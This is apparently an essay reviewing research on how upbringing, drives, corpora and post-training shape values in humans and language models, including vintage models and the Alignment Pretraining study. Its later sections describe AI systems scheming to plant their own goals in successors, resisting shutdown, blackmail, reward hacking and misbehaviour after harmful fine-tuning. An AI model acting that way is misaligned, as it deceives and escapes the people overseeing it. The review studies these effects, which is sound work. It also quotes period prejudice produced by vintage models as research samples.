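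He starts from the premise that a conditional response needs more genes than an unconditional one. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs genes for fur, plus genes for sensing cold and for linking the two. Someone who watches the fur appear may wrongly attribute it entirely to the weather.

Yudkowsky then treats absorbing culture as a conditional response of this kind. A fish can't be raised as a Mormon because it lacks that response. Children also do more than copy, since those who grow up among adults speaking makeshift mixtures of languages develop a creole, with a grammar that the adults' speech lacked. Finally, he assumes that an AI will respond to its upbringing only in ways its programmers have deliberately provided for.

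The animal experiments support the first two steps. BALB mice found company unrewarding even when a mother from a sociable strain raised them, so the same upbringing had different effects depending on what the mice had inherited. Human attachment may be another example. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* reports that the largest genetic study of adult attachment put the heritability of anxious attachment at 45% and of avoidant attachment at 39%, and found no effect of growing up in the same home. Ordinary differences in parents' warmth may matter little as long as a child receives enough warmth.

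Yudkowsky's Soviet example is weaker. He argues that the Soviets failed to raise selfless workers because human nature has no response that would turn indoctrination into selflessness. But Soviet children also saw how the adults around them behaved, and they may have learned more from that than from the indoctrination.

The assumption about machines has held up least well. Yudkowsky asked whether programmers would write, line by line, the code that makes a neglected AI resent its makers. Nobody wrote such code for language models, yet a base model can continue an insult with an angry reply, because its training corpus contains many angry replies to insults. The corpus records how people respond to good and bad treatment, and a network that learns to predict that text can reproduce those responses.

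A narrower version of the argument still holds. Something in the learner has to turn experience into values. In a language model the training procedure does this, and it works very differently from a child's motivation.

### Where wants come from

Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two subsystems. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), he assigns more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, to a learning subsystem that starts with no learned content. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a steering subsystem that genes specify in detail. The steering subsystem supplies the rewards that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. In the new version of his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that every human desire, including compassion and the wish for justice, comes directly or indirectly from these rewards.

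His main reason is that prediction alone produces beliefs about how things are, without any wish to change them. He points to MuZero, a program that learned to play games from rewards. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. He also notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting.

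The rodent findings are good evidence that inherited circuits can drive social behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that such circuits produce a human sense of justice, and Byrnes calls his own account of how they might, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a sketch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would also reject his starting point, because they think the cortex comes with specialised abilities. The MuZero example shows that a program built to pursue rewards needs rewards, but other kinds of learner may not.

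In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes contrasts how people imitate with how a base model does. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. People copy when they want to, and whether they want to depends on rewards. A model doesn't choose what to copy in pretraining. When the next letter in the corpus is "a", the training algorithm makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context, whoever wrote the text.

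In a language model, then, predicting and acting are the same operation, so Byrnes's rule that prediction can't produce wants doesn't apply in the usual way. A base model can favor obedience in its answers because its corpus does, without needing a drive towards obedience or anything else. Pope, however, thinks in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that people's values form on principles not very different from those of current deep learning. Even if he is right, we still need to ask what plays the part of the innate rewards in a language model.

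Byrnes estimated in 2025 that about 99% of the explanation for a language model's competent behaviour is that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. He illustrated this with invented probabilities of a network correctly producing a hard mathematical proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on preferences and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On these figures, pretraining raises the probability by 47 orders of magnitude and later training raises it by about two and a half.

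That is a reasonable way to apportion ability but misleading for values. Raising the probability that a model agrees with a statement about obedience from 30% to 70% little more than doubles it, but reverses the model's usual position. A corpus usually contains both sides of a moral question, so a small amount of later training could decide which side the model takes. Byrnes himself describes post-training as favoring some pretrained patterns over others.

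### Can genes specify a value directly?

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that evolution mostly can't write values straight into the brain and has to rely on learning instead. The concept of death, for example, forms in the brain as a child learns about the world, and probably involves different neurons in different people. To make people fear death directly, the genome would have to contain instructions for finding those neurons before they represented anything. Engineers who want an AI to value trees have the same problem, since they can't know before training which parts of the network will represent a tree.

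The senses are different because genes determine where their signals arrive in the brain. Turner thinks the genome could easily connect a crude cute-face detector to retinal cells and have it trigger a reward. He concludes that genes supply fairly simple circuits like this one, along with the brain's general layout and learning rules, and that most values form as a person learns under their influence.

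Turner doubts that genes could locate the concept of a person by its position in the brain. That would require the concept to form in the same place relative to the visual areas in everyone, but people blind from birth develop a very different layout and still care about others. He initially put the chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought below 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

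Critics replied that evolution has better shortcuts than Turner allows. One pointed out that animals had circuits for regulating hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex. The newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from the body, so the thought of an armed stranger comes to activate the old fear circuits without the genome having to specify where in the brain that thought is represented. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits more, but asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts.

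Another critic suggests that a crude innate detector can guide learning until a precise concept takes over. For example, a newly hatched chick follows almost any large moving thing nearby, normally its parent, and later follows only that individual. Turner answers that the chick's detector relies on sight, and that genes can already shape the senses.

The sheep and goats are consistent with this account. Males raised by the other species later courted that species, so their genes can't have contained a fixed preference for their own kind. An instruction to become attached to whoever provides early care would be enough to explain this. It relies on signals the newborn can sense, and the preference it produces depends on which species raises the animal.

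In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that Turner's argument conflicts with the twin studies. He added that genes build hearts and lungs without needing access to the finished organ. Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, replied that he expected genes to explain about 50% of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He argued that genes must act indirectly. Small inherited differences in rewards could easily lead two people to different politics.

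Byrnes sketches such a route in the same exchange. In his example, Alice's inherited rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she has a sheltered childhood and never encounters them. She finds and adopts them as an adult, so her genes influence her politics only then. If so, heritability should rise with age, and some evidence supports this. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports a twin study in which genetic differences in conservatism appeared only after the age of 20. Kandler and colleagues expected the same for authoritarianism and social dominance, but found no significant change in the genetic share between the ages of 15 and 27. They caution that their age groups may have been too small to detect one.

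### What a transformer has in place of drives

Some of what a genome provides has a counterpart in an architecture. Byrnes thinks genes set the cortex's large-scale wiring, which predisposes each area to learn particular kinds of pattern. He compares this to an untrained image-recognition network, whose designer has chosen which layers connect and how nearby pixels relate, but which still has to learn every specific pattern. The transformer's attention mechanism is a design decision of this kind.

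But the genome also supplies rewards, such as those for satisfying hunger or an infant's need to be held, and a standard transformer has none. The same components process a sermon and a recipe, and nothing in the design favors one moral view over another before training.

Turner's argument about genes applies even more strongly here. A designer who wanted an architecture to value obedience couldn't point to the weights that represent obedience, because before training none do. The genome avoids this problem by attaching rewards to the senses. A designer could similarly penalise certain tokens, since tokens have fixed positions in the vocabulary. But that penalty would belong to the training objective or an output filter, and ordinary transformers contain nothing like it.

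For these reasons, an architecture is less likely to have a strong direct effect on a model's values than a genome is to have one on a person's. It could still have an indirect effect, because one design may be better than another at picking up a rare opinion, or at keeping track of who is speaking in a long text, and so absorb a different mixture of views from the same corpus. These effects would probably depend heavily on the text, as did the effect of the invented architecture C, which appeared only in the interaction. Measuring the size of such effects requires comparing architectures.

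The training objective is a closer counterpart to innate drives than the architecture is, because it determines what the learner does with its experience. During pretraining, the objective is to predict text, which pushes the model to imitate honest and dishonest writers alike. Reinforcement learning is more like hunger and pain, because it makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

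An objective of this kind can override the behaviour a model learns from text. Byrnes cited a program that learned to pause Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. He also worried that rewarding a language model for success by any means would favour cheating over the decent behaviour it picked up from human writing, and expected this pressure to grow as developers used more reinforcement learning. How far post-training changes values is an empirical question, but his argument is a reason to look for large effects.

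Rewards are still an imperfect match for drives. Drives act on a child from birth, while reinforcement learning usually begins after a language model has trained on a vast amount of text. The content of the reward can also come from culture. If people rank the model's answers, their judgements act on it as a drive would, but they express the raters' values and so belong to its training culture. A reward for passing a software test reflects much less of anyone's moral outlook. It is therefore better to record the objective separately than to count it as part of the architecture, even though it works like an instinct.

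### How else models differ from children

People partly choose their own surroundings. A conservative young adult can pick conservative friends and news sources, which strengthens the original leaning. A twin study counts the result as genetic. In pretraining, developers choose what a model reads, so two architectures with slightly different tendencies can't become more different by choosing different texts. Reinforcement learning partly allows this kind of amplification, because the model's own answers determine which behaviour the rewards can strengthen.

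A corpus also stays the same whatever the network predicts, whereas parents respond to their child. Byrnes describes a strong-willed child whose parents become stricter and less affectionate as a result. Any lasting effect of their strictness would count towards heritability, because it began with the child's genes. Human raters and simulated users do respond to a model, so this difference applies to pretraining more than to later stages.

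Developers have far more control over a model than parents have over a child. Parents can praise and punish, but they have no direct access to the child's reward system, which evolution may have made hard for others to manipulate. Developers can set a model's reward however they like and change it for the next version. They choose architectures largely for how well and how efficiently these learn to predict text, whereas natural selection shaped human drives over a very long period of family and group life. We therefore have no reason to expect an architecture to predispose a model to learn moral values.

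Models are also much easier to experiment on than people. Researchers can copy a network exactly, including its random starting weights, and choose the training data for each copy. The closest psychologists can get is to study identical twins, and they can't choose the homes the twins grow up in.

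## What happens when one architecture is trained on text from another era or political camp?

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) describes two language models with the same architecture, trained on text from different eras. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Its "modern twin" was trained on today's web. If the two models give different moral answers, their architecture can't be the reason, but factors other than the age of the text could be.

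A vintage model, such as talkie, learns only from text written before a chosen date. Levine and colleagues note that today's models are all closely related, because they learned from the web or from text that web-trained models produced. Researchers who study only these models can't tell whether a finding holds for human language and culture in general or only for the web.

Modern models are good at playing the part of someone from 1930, but they may endorse very different views when nobody asks them to play a part, so a vintage model can still be useful. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to answer 866 questions as writers from between 1831 and 1930 would have. A program that estimates the date of prose placed GPT-6 Astra's answers about 4 years too late on average, and those of talkie's chat version about 13 years too late. But the modern models exaggerated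 whatever now seems foreign about the period, for example by making female characters too pious.

### One network, two libraries

The modern twin was trained on FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. According to the release notes from talkie-lm, the project's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, training each twin took the same amount of computation. Since the networks are also the same size, they must have processed about the same number of tokens.

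This is the closest anyone has come to cross-fostering a language model of this size. It resembles moving half of a brood to another dialect area, except that the two models have identical designs and their upbringings differ far more. The two models would fill one row of the invented table of two architectures and two corpora. Comparing them can show how much a change of corpus matters for this architecture, but not whether another architecture would respond the same way. With only one large model per corpus, the comparison also can't show how much of a difference is due to chance.

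Levine and colleagues compared the twins on ability, not values. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the performance gap.

They also tested whether vintage models could learn to program from a few examples. They showed pairs of vintage and modern models a few short Python functions, then allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse, which is unsurprising because the web contains a lot of code, but they improved slowly with scale. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, a model was shown a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

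The old corpus therefore changed the network's knowledge much more than its grasp of ordinary language. That is encouraging for comparing values, because differences in moral answers would be hard to interpret if one model couldn't understand the questions.

Underwood and colleagues compared the twin models on historical text. Each model assigned probabilities to an authentic period answer and several wrong ones, and scored a point if the authentic answer got the highest probability.

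| Task | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in period text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing as a particular person or publication | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Talkie did better on all three, including knowledge, where it had trailed on modern tests. Some questions are about opinions. One asks how the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have judged, in 1922, the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The authentic answer credits Indians themselves, while a wrong one, from a British commission's report of 1882, credits Macaulay. A high score on such questions shows that a model can predict who held which view, but it doesn't show which view the model itself tends to express.

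### What else differs between the twins

Nobody published digital text in 1930, so software had to transcribe talkie's corpus from scanned pages. In one passage of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Emerald City" became "Emerald Cit4" followed by a string of symbols. Newer software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 68%.

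For this reason alone, Talkie has probably learned less from each token than its twin. A model that has learned less tends to answer closer to chance, which can look like a moderate opinion on a moral question.

The two corpora also cover different subjects in different styles. Talkie's consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court rulings, while the web contains far more casual writing. Differences between the twins could therefore come from the type of writing they were trained on rather than its era.

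Talkie also does not represent 1930 in particular. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports asking 100 copies of talkie what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. One answer named Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his likely successor. When Breen asked 70 copies about their age, job and home, most of the answers described men, and a surprising number gave London as home. The jobs in the answers, such as physician and journalist, were those of people who got into print at the time.

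Some later text also got into the corpus. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-weight version can also give some facts about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested talkie's chat version on events from before and after its cutoff. It gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of the 719 earlier events and none of the 1,025 later ones. By a looser standard that ignored the year, it got 0.9% of the later events right.

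Leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts. For example, a modern introduction to a Victorian novel might criticise the novel's treatment of servants without mentioning any event that shows when the introduction was written. Luo and colleagues warn that researchers can detect later social values only by eliciting particular answers from the model and judging each one. The leak probably makes talkie more modern than it should be, which would lead researchers to underestimate the effect of the old text.

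Post-training also introduced modern influence into talkie's chat version. Levine and colleagues first trained it on examples drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to produce answers that Claude rated more highly. Claude's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during this stage. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6.

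Claude was supposed to judge only how well talkie followed instructions, but a judge's other preferences can also affect the training. After this training, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in the style of online list articles. If the training can introduce a modern format, it can also introduce modern moral caution. The etiquette manuals have the opposite effect. Breen thinks they make the chat version closer to the late Victorian era than to the 1920s, although the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s.

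The public release includes only a base version of the modern twin, so comparing it with talkie's chat version would mix the effect of old text with that of Claude. Comparing the two base models avoids this problem, but a less obvious difference remains, because the modern twin was trained on text about AI systems and talkie on almost none.

### How to compare the twins' values

No one appears to have published a comparison of the twins' values. It would be fairly easy to run, since both base models are public. Researchers could compare the probabilities the models assign to prewritten sentences.

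To test whether old text biases a model against wives who work, researchers could compare two models with the same architecture, one trained on old text and one on recent text. They could give each model the words "For a married woman to take a paid job is" and compare the log-probabilities of "wrong" and "right" as the next word. They would then repeat the test with "a married man", because a model might give "wrong" a higher probability in such sentences for either sex.

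In an invented example, talkie's log-odds of "wrong" over "right" are 0.9 for the married woman and 0.3 for the married man, a difference of 0.6. In the modern twin, they are 0.2 and 0.3, a difference of −0.1. The two differences are 0.7 apart. Since e^0.7 is about 2, the old text would have roughly doubled the odds of "wrong" for married women relative to married men.

A question's wording can also affect a model's score. Luo and colleagues rewrote the questions of a modern common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s, keeping the subject and difficulty the same. The score of GPT-2 XL, an older web-trained model, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%, while that of their own vintage model rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. Researchers should therefore ask each moral question in both old and modern English, because a difference that appears in only one of them may have more to do with style than values.

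The choice of questions matters just as much. If researchers ask only about subjects on which opinion has changed since 1930, they will find a large difference, but it won't show how far the twins disagree in general. A fair set of questions would also include subjects such as theft and cruelty to animals, where the twins may well agree.

Even a clear result would not show whether the age of the text, the scanning errors or the type of writing caused it. Researchers could test this by training smaller models, one on modern text with artificial scanning errors and another on modern books and newspapers instead of web pages. If these models still differed from a vintage model, the age of the text would be a much more convincing explanation. Several training runs on each corpus would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

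### Talkie against GPT-5.5

The closest published evidence compares talkie with a different model, GPT-5.5. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) studied whether talking to a model from the past would change people's belief that morals have declined. For an experiment with 240 participants, they collected both models' moral verdicts on twelve subjects, including contraception, abortion, the death penalty, same-sex relations and women in high political office. The models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve.

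Most of the topics came from old opinion polls. A 1936 poll, for example, asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. Yakura and colleagues turned each question into an unfinished sentence and had the model complete it with a one-word verdict, followed by a reason.

Talkie called the death penalty for murder "justifiable", on the grounds that no punishment for so dreadful a crime could be too severe. It also called hitting or spanking a misbehaving child justifiable, "because it prevents him from doing worse". It called interracial marriage "unsuccessful", because racial differences were "hostile to harmony in marriage". When participants talked to talkie freely, they often found that it endorsed equality in general but contradicted this when asked about particular groups.

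These answers sound like the period, but the ten disagreements are a poor measure of how far the models' values differ, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects. They took four of the twelve from a survey whose questions they had ranked by how much public opinion had changed over the decades. They say the set doesn't represent moral questions in general.

The procedure also made the models look more decided than they were. Yakura and colleagues sampled talkie's answer to each question 25 times and usually kept one that matched its most common verdict. Talkie approved of euthanasia and spanking in some answers and disapproved in others, so the defence of spanking is only one of the positions it took. In 94 of 300 initial attempts, GPT-5.5 avoided taking sides by judging the question rather than the act, so the researchers forced it to choose between a positive and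 a negative verdict.

Talkie's answers also didn't match the old polls especially well. On the eight subjects taken from Gallup polls, its answers matched the majority's on five, while coin tosses would match four on average. Some mismatch is to be expected, because the polls were all taken after talkie's cutoff, the oldest by several years and the latest in 1969. Talkie was also trained on the work of published writers, whose opinions may have differed from the public's.

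The larger problem is that talkie and GPT-5.5 differ not only in their text but also in size, ability and the rest of their training. GPT-5.5's reluctance to take sides seems to come from post-training. It is also unclear which version of talkie gave the verdicts. One appendix of *Time Machine Experiments* describes the model that participants used as instruction-tuned, while another states that it had no instruction tuning. If participants used the tuned version, Claude helped shape the verdicts that are supposed to represent 1930.

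The comparison therefore can't show how much the corpus matters. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge the differences in size and training, and recommend comparing talkie with its modern twin, which is a closer match. Their results are still useful for planning that comparison, because they show that talkie can give coherent moral verdicts and on which subjects it and its twin are likely to differ.

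### English from before 1914, Polish from before 1919

Luo and colleagues built a vintage model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion weights. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, about 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. In post-training, they kept modern influence out of the answers more strictly than talkie's developers did. Each answer could use only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". The instructions were partly modern, however, because Claude Opus wrote them for the first 1,000 examples.

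TypewriterLM follows the design of Meta's Llama 3, so the two can be roughly compared. As expected, TypewriterLM assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after its cutoff than to descriptions of earlier ones, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no such drop. This evidence, too, concerns knowledge, because Luo and colleagues did not measure moral views. They describe the model as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview".

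A much smaller project in Polish gives direct evidence of old prejudice. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three models, with 47, 107 and 349 million weights, on about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918. Most of the documents are newspapers and magazines. Kocur gave the two larger models the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a common heading at the time. The 107-million-weight model continued with a hostile stereotype of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model imitated a statistical report, with invented, contradictory figures. It put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at about 700,000, then gave 82,000 as the number of all Jews who had once lived there.

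Kocur cautions that this prompt named the subject, so its output shows only that the models can produce such writing. To see what they write unprompted, Kocur collected 2,577 continuations of neutral passages from the largest model. A word list flagged 320 of them, about 12%, for mentioning a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of the 320 and judged 3 to be prejudiced. If those 32 are typical of the flagged texts, roughly 1% of all the continuations were prejudiced. That estimate is very imprecise, because the upper bound for the prejudiced share of flagged texts is seven times the lower bound, and it relies on one person's judgements.

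Automated judges disagreed too much to help. Five current language models scored 301 continuations from an earlier version of the list, using the same written definition of prejudice. The strictest labeled 39.9% of them prejudiced, and the most lenient 6.3%. A comparison of old and modern models that uses only one AI judge could therefore depend heavily on which judge is chosen.

The Polish models also have no counterpart with the same architecture trained on modern text. Kocur compared them with two modern Polish models, but on vocabulary and spelling, not prejudice. Training all three models cost about $104 in rented computing, so it would be cheap to train the same networks on modern Polish and count prejudiced continuations in both sets of models.

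The spelling results show more precisely how a model resembles its corpus. Polish printers of the period used two spellings for words like "commission", *komisya* and *komisja*, and the second became standard after 1918. The newer form accounts for 28% of such words in Kocur's corpus and 27% in the largest model's writing. The two modern models used it at least 95% of the time, even when told to write like a newspaper of 1905.

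The vintage model reproduced the mixture of spellings in its corpus rather than just the more common one. But the text immediately before its answer could easily shift that mixture. After four passages in the older spelling, the model's use of the newer form fell from 27% to 3%. The two modern models also moved towards the older spelling, but still used the newer one in 45% and 77% of cases. If opinions behave similarly, a corpus in which writers disagree will give a model several opinions, and the prompt will strongly affect which one appears. That would fit talkie's split verdicts on euthanasia, and is another reason to test values with many differently worded questions.

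### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

In an older and smaller experiment, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*) kept the network the same, changed the text and measured political views, which the talkie studies have not yet done. They started with two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each with little more than 100 million weights. They trained copies of both on six further collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and the same three categories from Reddit.

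The researchers then gave each copy the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores economic views from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and social views from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). RoBERTa is built to fill in blanks, so they compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and they used another program to classify whether the response expressed agreement.

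Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. In the most striking shift, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most of the other shifts were small. Reddit had more effect on social views and news had more effect on economic views, perhaps because political arguments on social media are more often about social issues. Feng and colleagues also compared text from before and after Donald Trump became president in 2017, and the later text tended to move the models further from the centre.

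These models had already finished pretraining on ordinary text, which contains writing from both camps, so the experiment tested only the effect of further training on one camp's text. A model trained only on that camp's writing from the start could differ much more, so the small shifts don't show that a corpus has little influence.

Besides giving the models a questionnaire, Feng and colleagues trained the politically altered copies to recognise hate speech. Copies previously trained on left-leaning text were better at spotting hatred of groups such as Black and LGBTQ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at spotting hatred of white people and men. The partisan text therefore still affected how the models classified other people's words after further training on a task that did not involve stating political opinions.

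## Can a small amount of text about AI change how a model behaves?

Talkie and its modern twin have almost no training text in common. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made a far smaller change, training four models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varying only the text about AI.

The web contains many stories and essays in which AI systems lie, seize power or resist shutdown. A model trained on this text may learn that AIs behave this way, and then do the same once a developer tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means that an AI acts against the intentions of the people it works for.

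### Four versions of one corpus

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The unfiltered model received the ordinary text. For the filtered model, a program removed every document that mentioned a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, an AI company or a technical term such as "large language model". It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "deceives". The researchers replaced the removed text, which was 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, with repeats of what remained. They chose to remove too much rather than miss something, so the filtered model also lost some text that had little to do with AI.

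The other two models received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. One model's documents described AI systems that misbehaved in a high-stakes situation, and the other's described AI systems that behaved well. Language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

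Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while it appears to follow the developers'. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about an AI in a similar situation. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether any effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

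The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over eight ways of presenting each question.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Only the comparison between the first two rows tests the effect of text that people wrote, and it supports the worry about the web. But adding good examples produced the largest change.

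### Why good examples had more effect than bad ones

On the questions with matching documents, good examples lowered the rate by 36 points, while bad examples raised it by only 6. One likely reason is that the ordinary text already contained many examples of AI misbehaving and fewer of it behaving well, so additional bad examples taught the model little. To check their filter, Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed machines or other non-human minds in conflict with people and very few showed AI behaving well. The documents weren't a random sample, so these proportions are only suggestive.

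Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. The documents about aligned AI often described a system that considered the harmful option, saw its appeal and turned it down. The filtered training data contained hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice.

Timing also explains part of the asymmetry. When the researchers added the synthetic text only during midtraining (the last 9% of base-model training), bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices to 67% and good examples lowered it to 6%. When they added it only in an extra billion tokens at the end, the rates were 73.5% and 1%. Both late versions used about a tenth as much synthetic text as the original runs.

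Bad examples can therefore have a large effect if they come late. The model that received them throughout became less misaligned early in midtraining, even though the proportion of bad examples had not changed, and Tice and colleagues could not explain why.

The late runs are also better evidence that bad examples do harm. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% could be the result of guessing, but guessing can't explain the 73.5% rate in the late runs.

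### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The researchers tested them again with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The unfiltered model now chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples throughout.

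With the system prompt, adding good examples only in midtraining, the last tenth of training, lowered the rate to 14%, about four-fifths of the improvement from adding them throughout. Without the system prompt, the rate was 24%, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model and 13% for the model given good examples throughout, so midtraining alone gave only half of the improvement. The effect of good examples therefore depended more on the prompt when they were added only in midtraining.

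Oddly, the model given bad examples throughout ended at 21%, better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clearer picture of it. But the models given bad examples late ended at 42 and 43%, worse than the unfiltered model. An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* also reported that a model given bad examples only in midtraining ended worse than its baseline. The order of the text may matter, or one of the runs may be a fluke, since the researchers trained only one model per condition, at a cost of about $35,000 each.

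The same draft reported that some models drifted back towards their base-model tendencies after further training on unrelated tasks, as if post-training had only covered those tendencies up. The drift did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with about a hundred times more data, and they added a note that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, had doubted in 2025 that such effects matter much in practice. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that they usually require extremely prominent text and little post-training afterward. The gap between 34% and 9% is evidence that the effects can survive substantial post-training. But with 2,800 documents per question, the text was very prominent, so the experiment doesn't show that a few well-known essays could have the same effect.

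### Did the models acquire values or learn about a character?

These models may have learned only how a character called "an AI" behaves in stories about AI safety, just as a model can learn to predict how a stern father behaves in a Victorian novel. Tice and colleagues put the words "You are an artificial intelligence" before each question to the base models, and they describe their test as a measure of how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave.

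A value the model has acquired should influence its choices across many subjects and roles, while a learned expectation about a character should matter mainly when the model plays that character in situations like those in the text. Both can produce the same answer to a single question, so telling them apart requires a wide range of tests.

The scenarios are a poor test of the difference because the aligned answer is so easy to spot. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time. When they asked the same network what a misaligned AI would choose, it picked the misaligned action 99% of the time.

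The answer format adds to the problem, because each reply was a single letter and midtraining had included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to make the format familiar. The synthetic documents also closely covered the material on the test. The result on held-out questions rules out simple memorisation, but those questions had the same author, subject and form as the rest. A model could do well on them just by learning that the AI in such stories leaves people in charge.

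Other results suggest that the effect was narrow. The four models hardly differed on a questionnaire about the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness. Before post-training, the model given good examples scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy than the unfiltered one, but post-training removed most of these differences. Adding fiction with a kind AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, was much less effective than adding the documents written to match the scenarios.

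Good examples also didn't protect a model from later bad training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects, and all four misbehaved in this way. After training on risky financial advice, the model given good examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

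A text about AI may change an AI assistant's behaviour just by changing what the model has learned about the assistant's character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, whatever the model has learned about the Assistant shapes how it behaves in use. But a text that changes only what the model has learned about this character may have a narrow effect. For example, learning that an AI accepts shutdown need not change a model's views on punishment or child-rearing.

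### Later experiments

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is the closest replication. The researchers trained models the size of o4-mini, one of the company's small reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents. They then trained them to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On the original questions, the models trained on good examples did best and those trained on bad examples did worst, as expected, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study.

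The order did not hold in more realistic tests. In conversations, the models given good and bad examples behaved similarly on all but two measures. Models given good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, and those given bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model without the extra documents. OpenAI suggests that text of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model, or make the model better at noticing when it is being tested.

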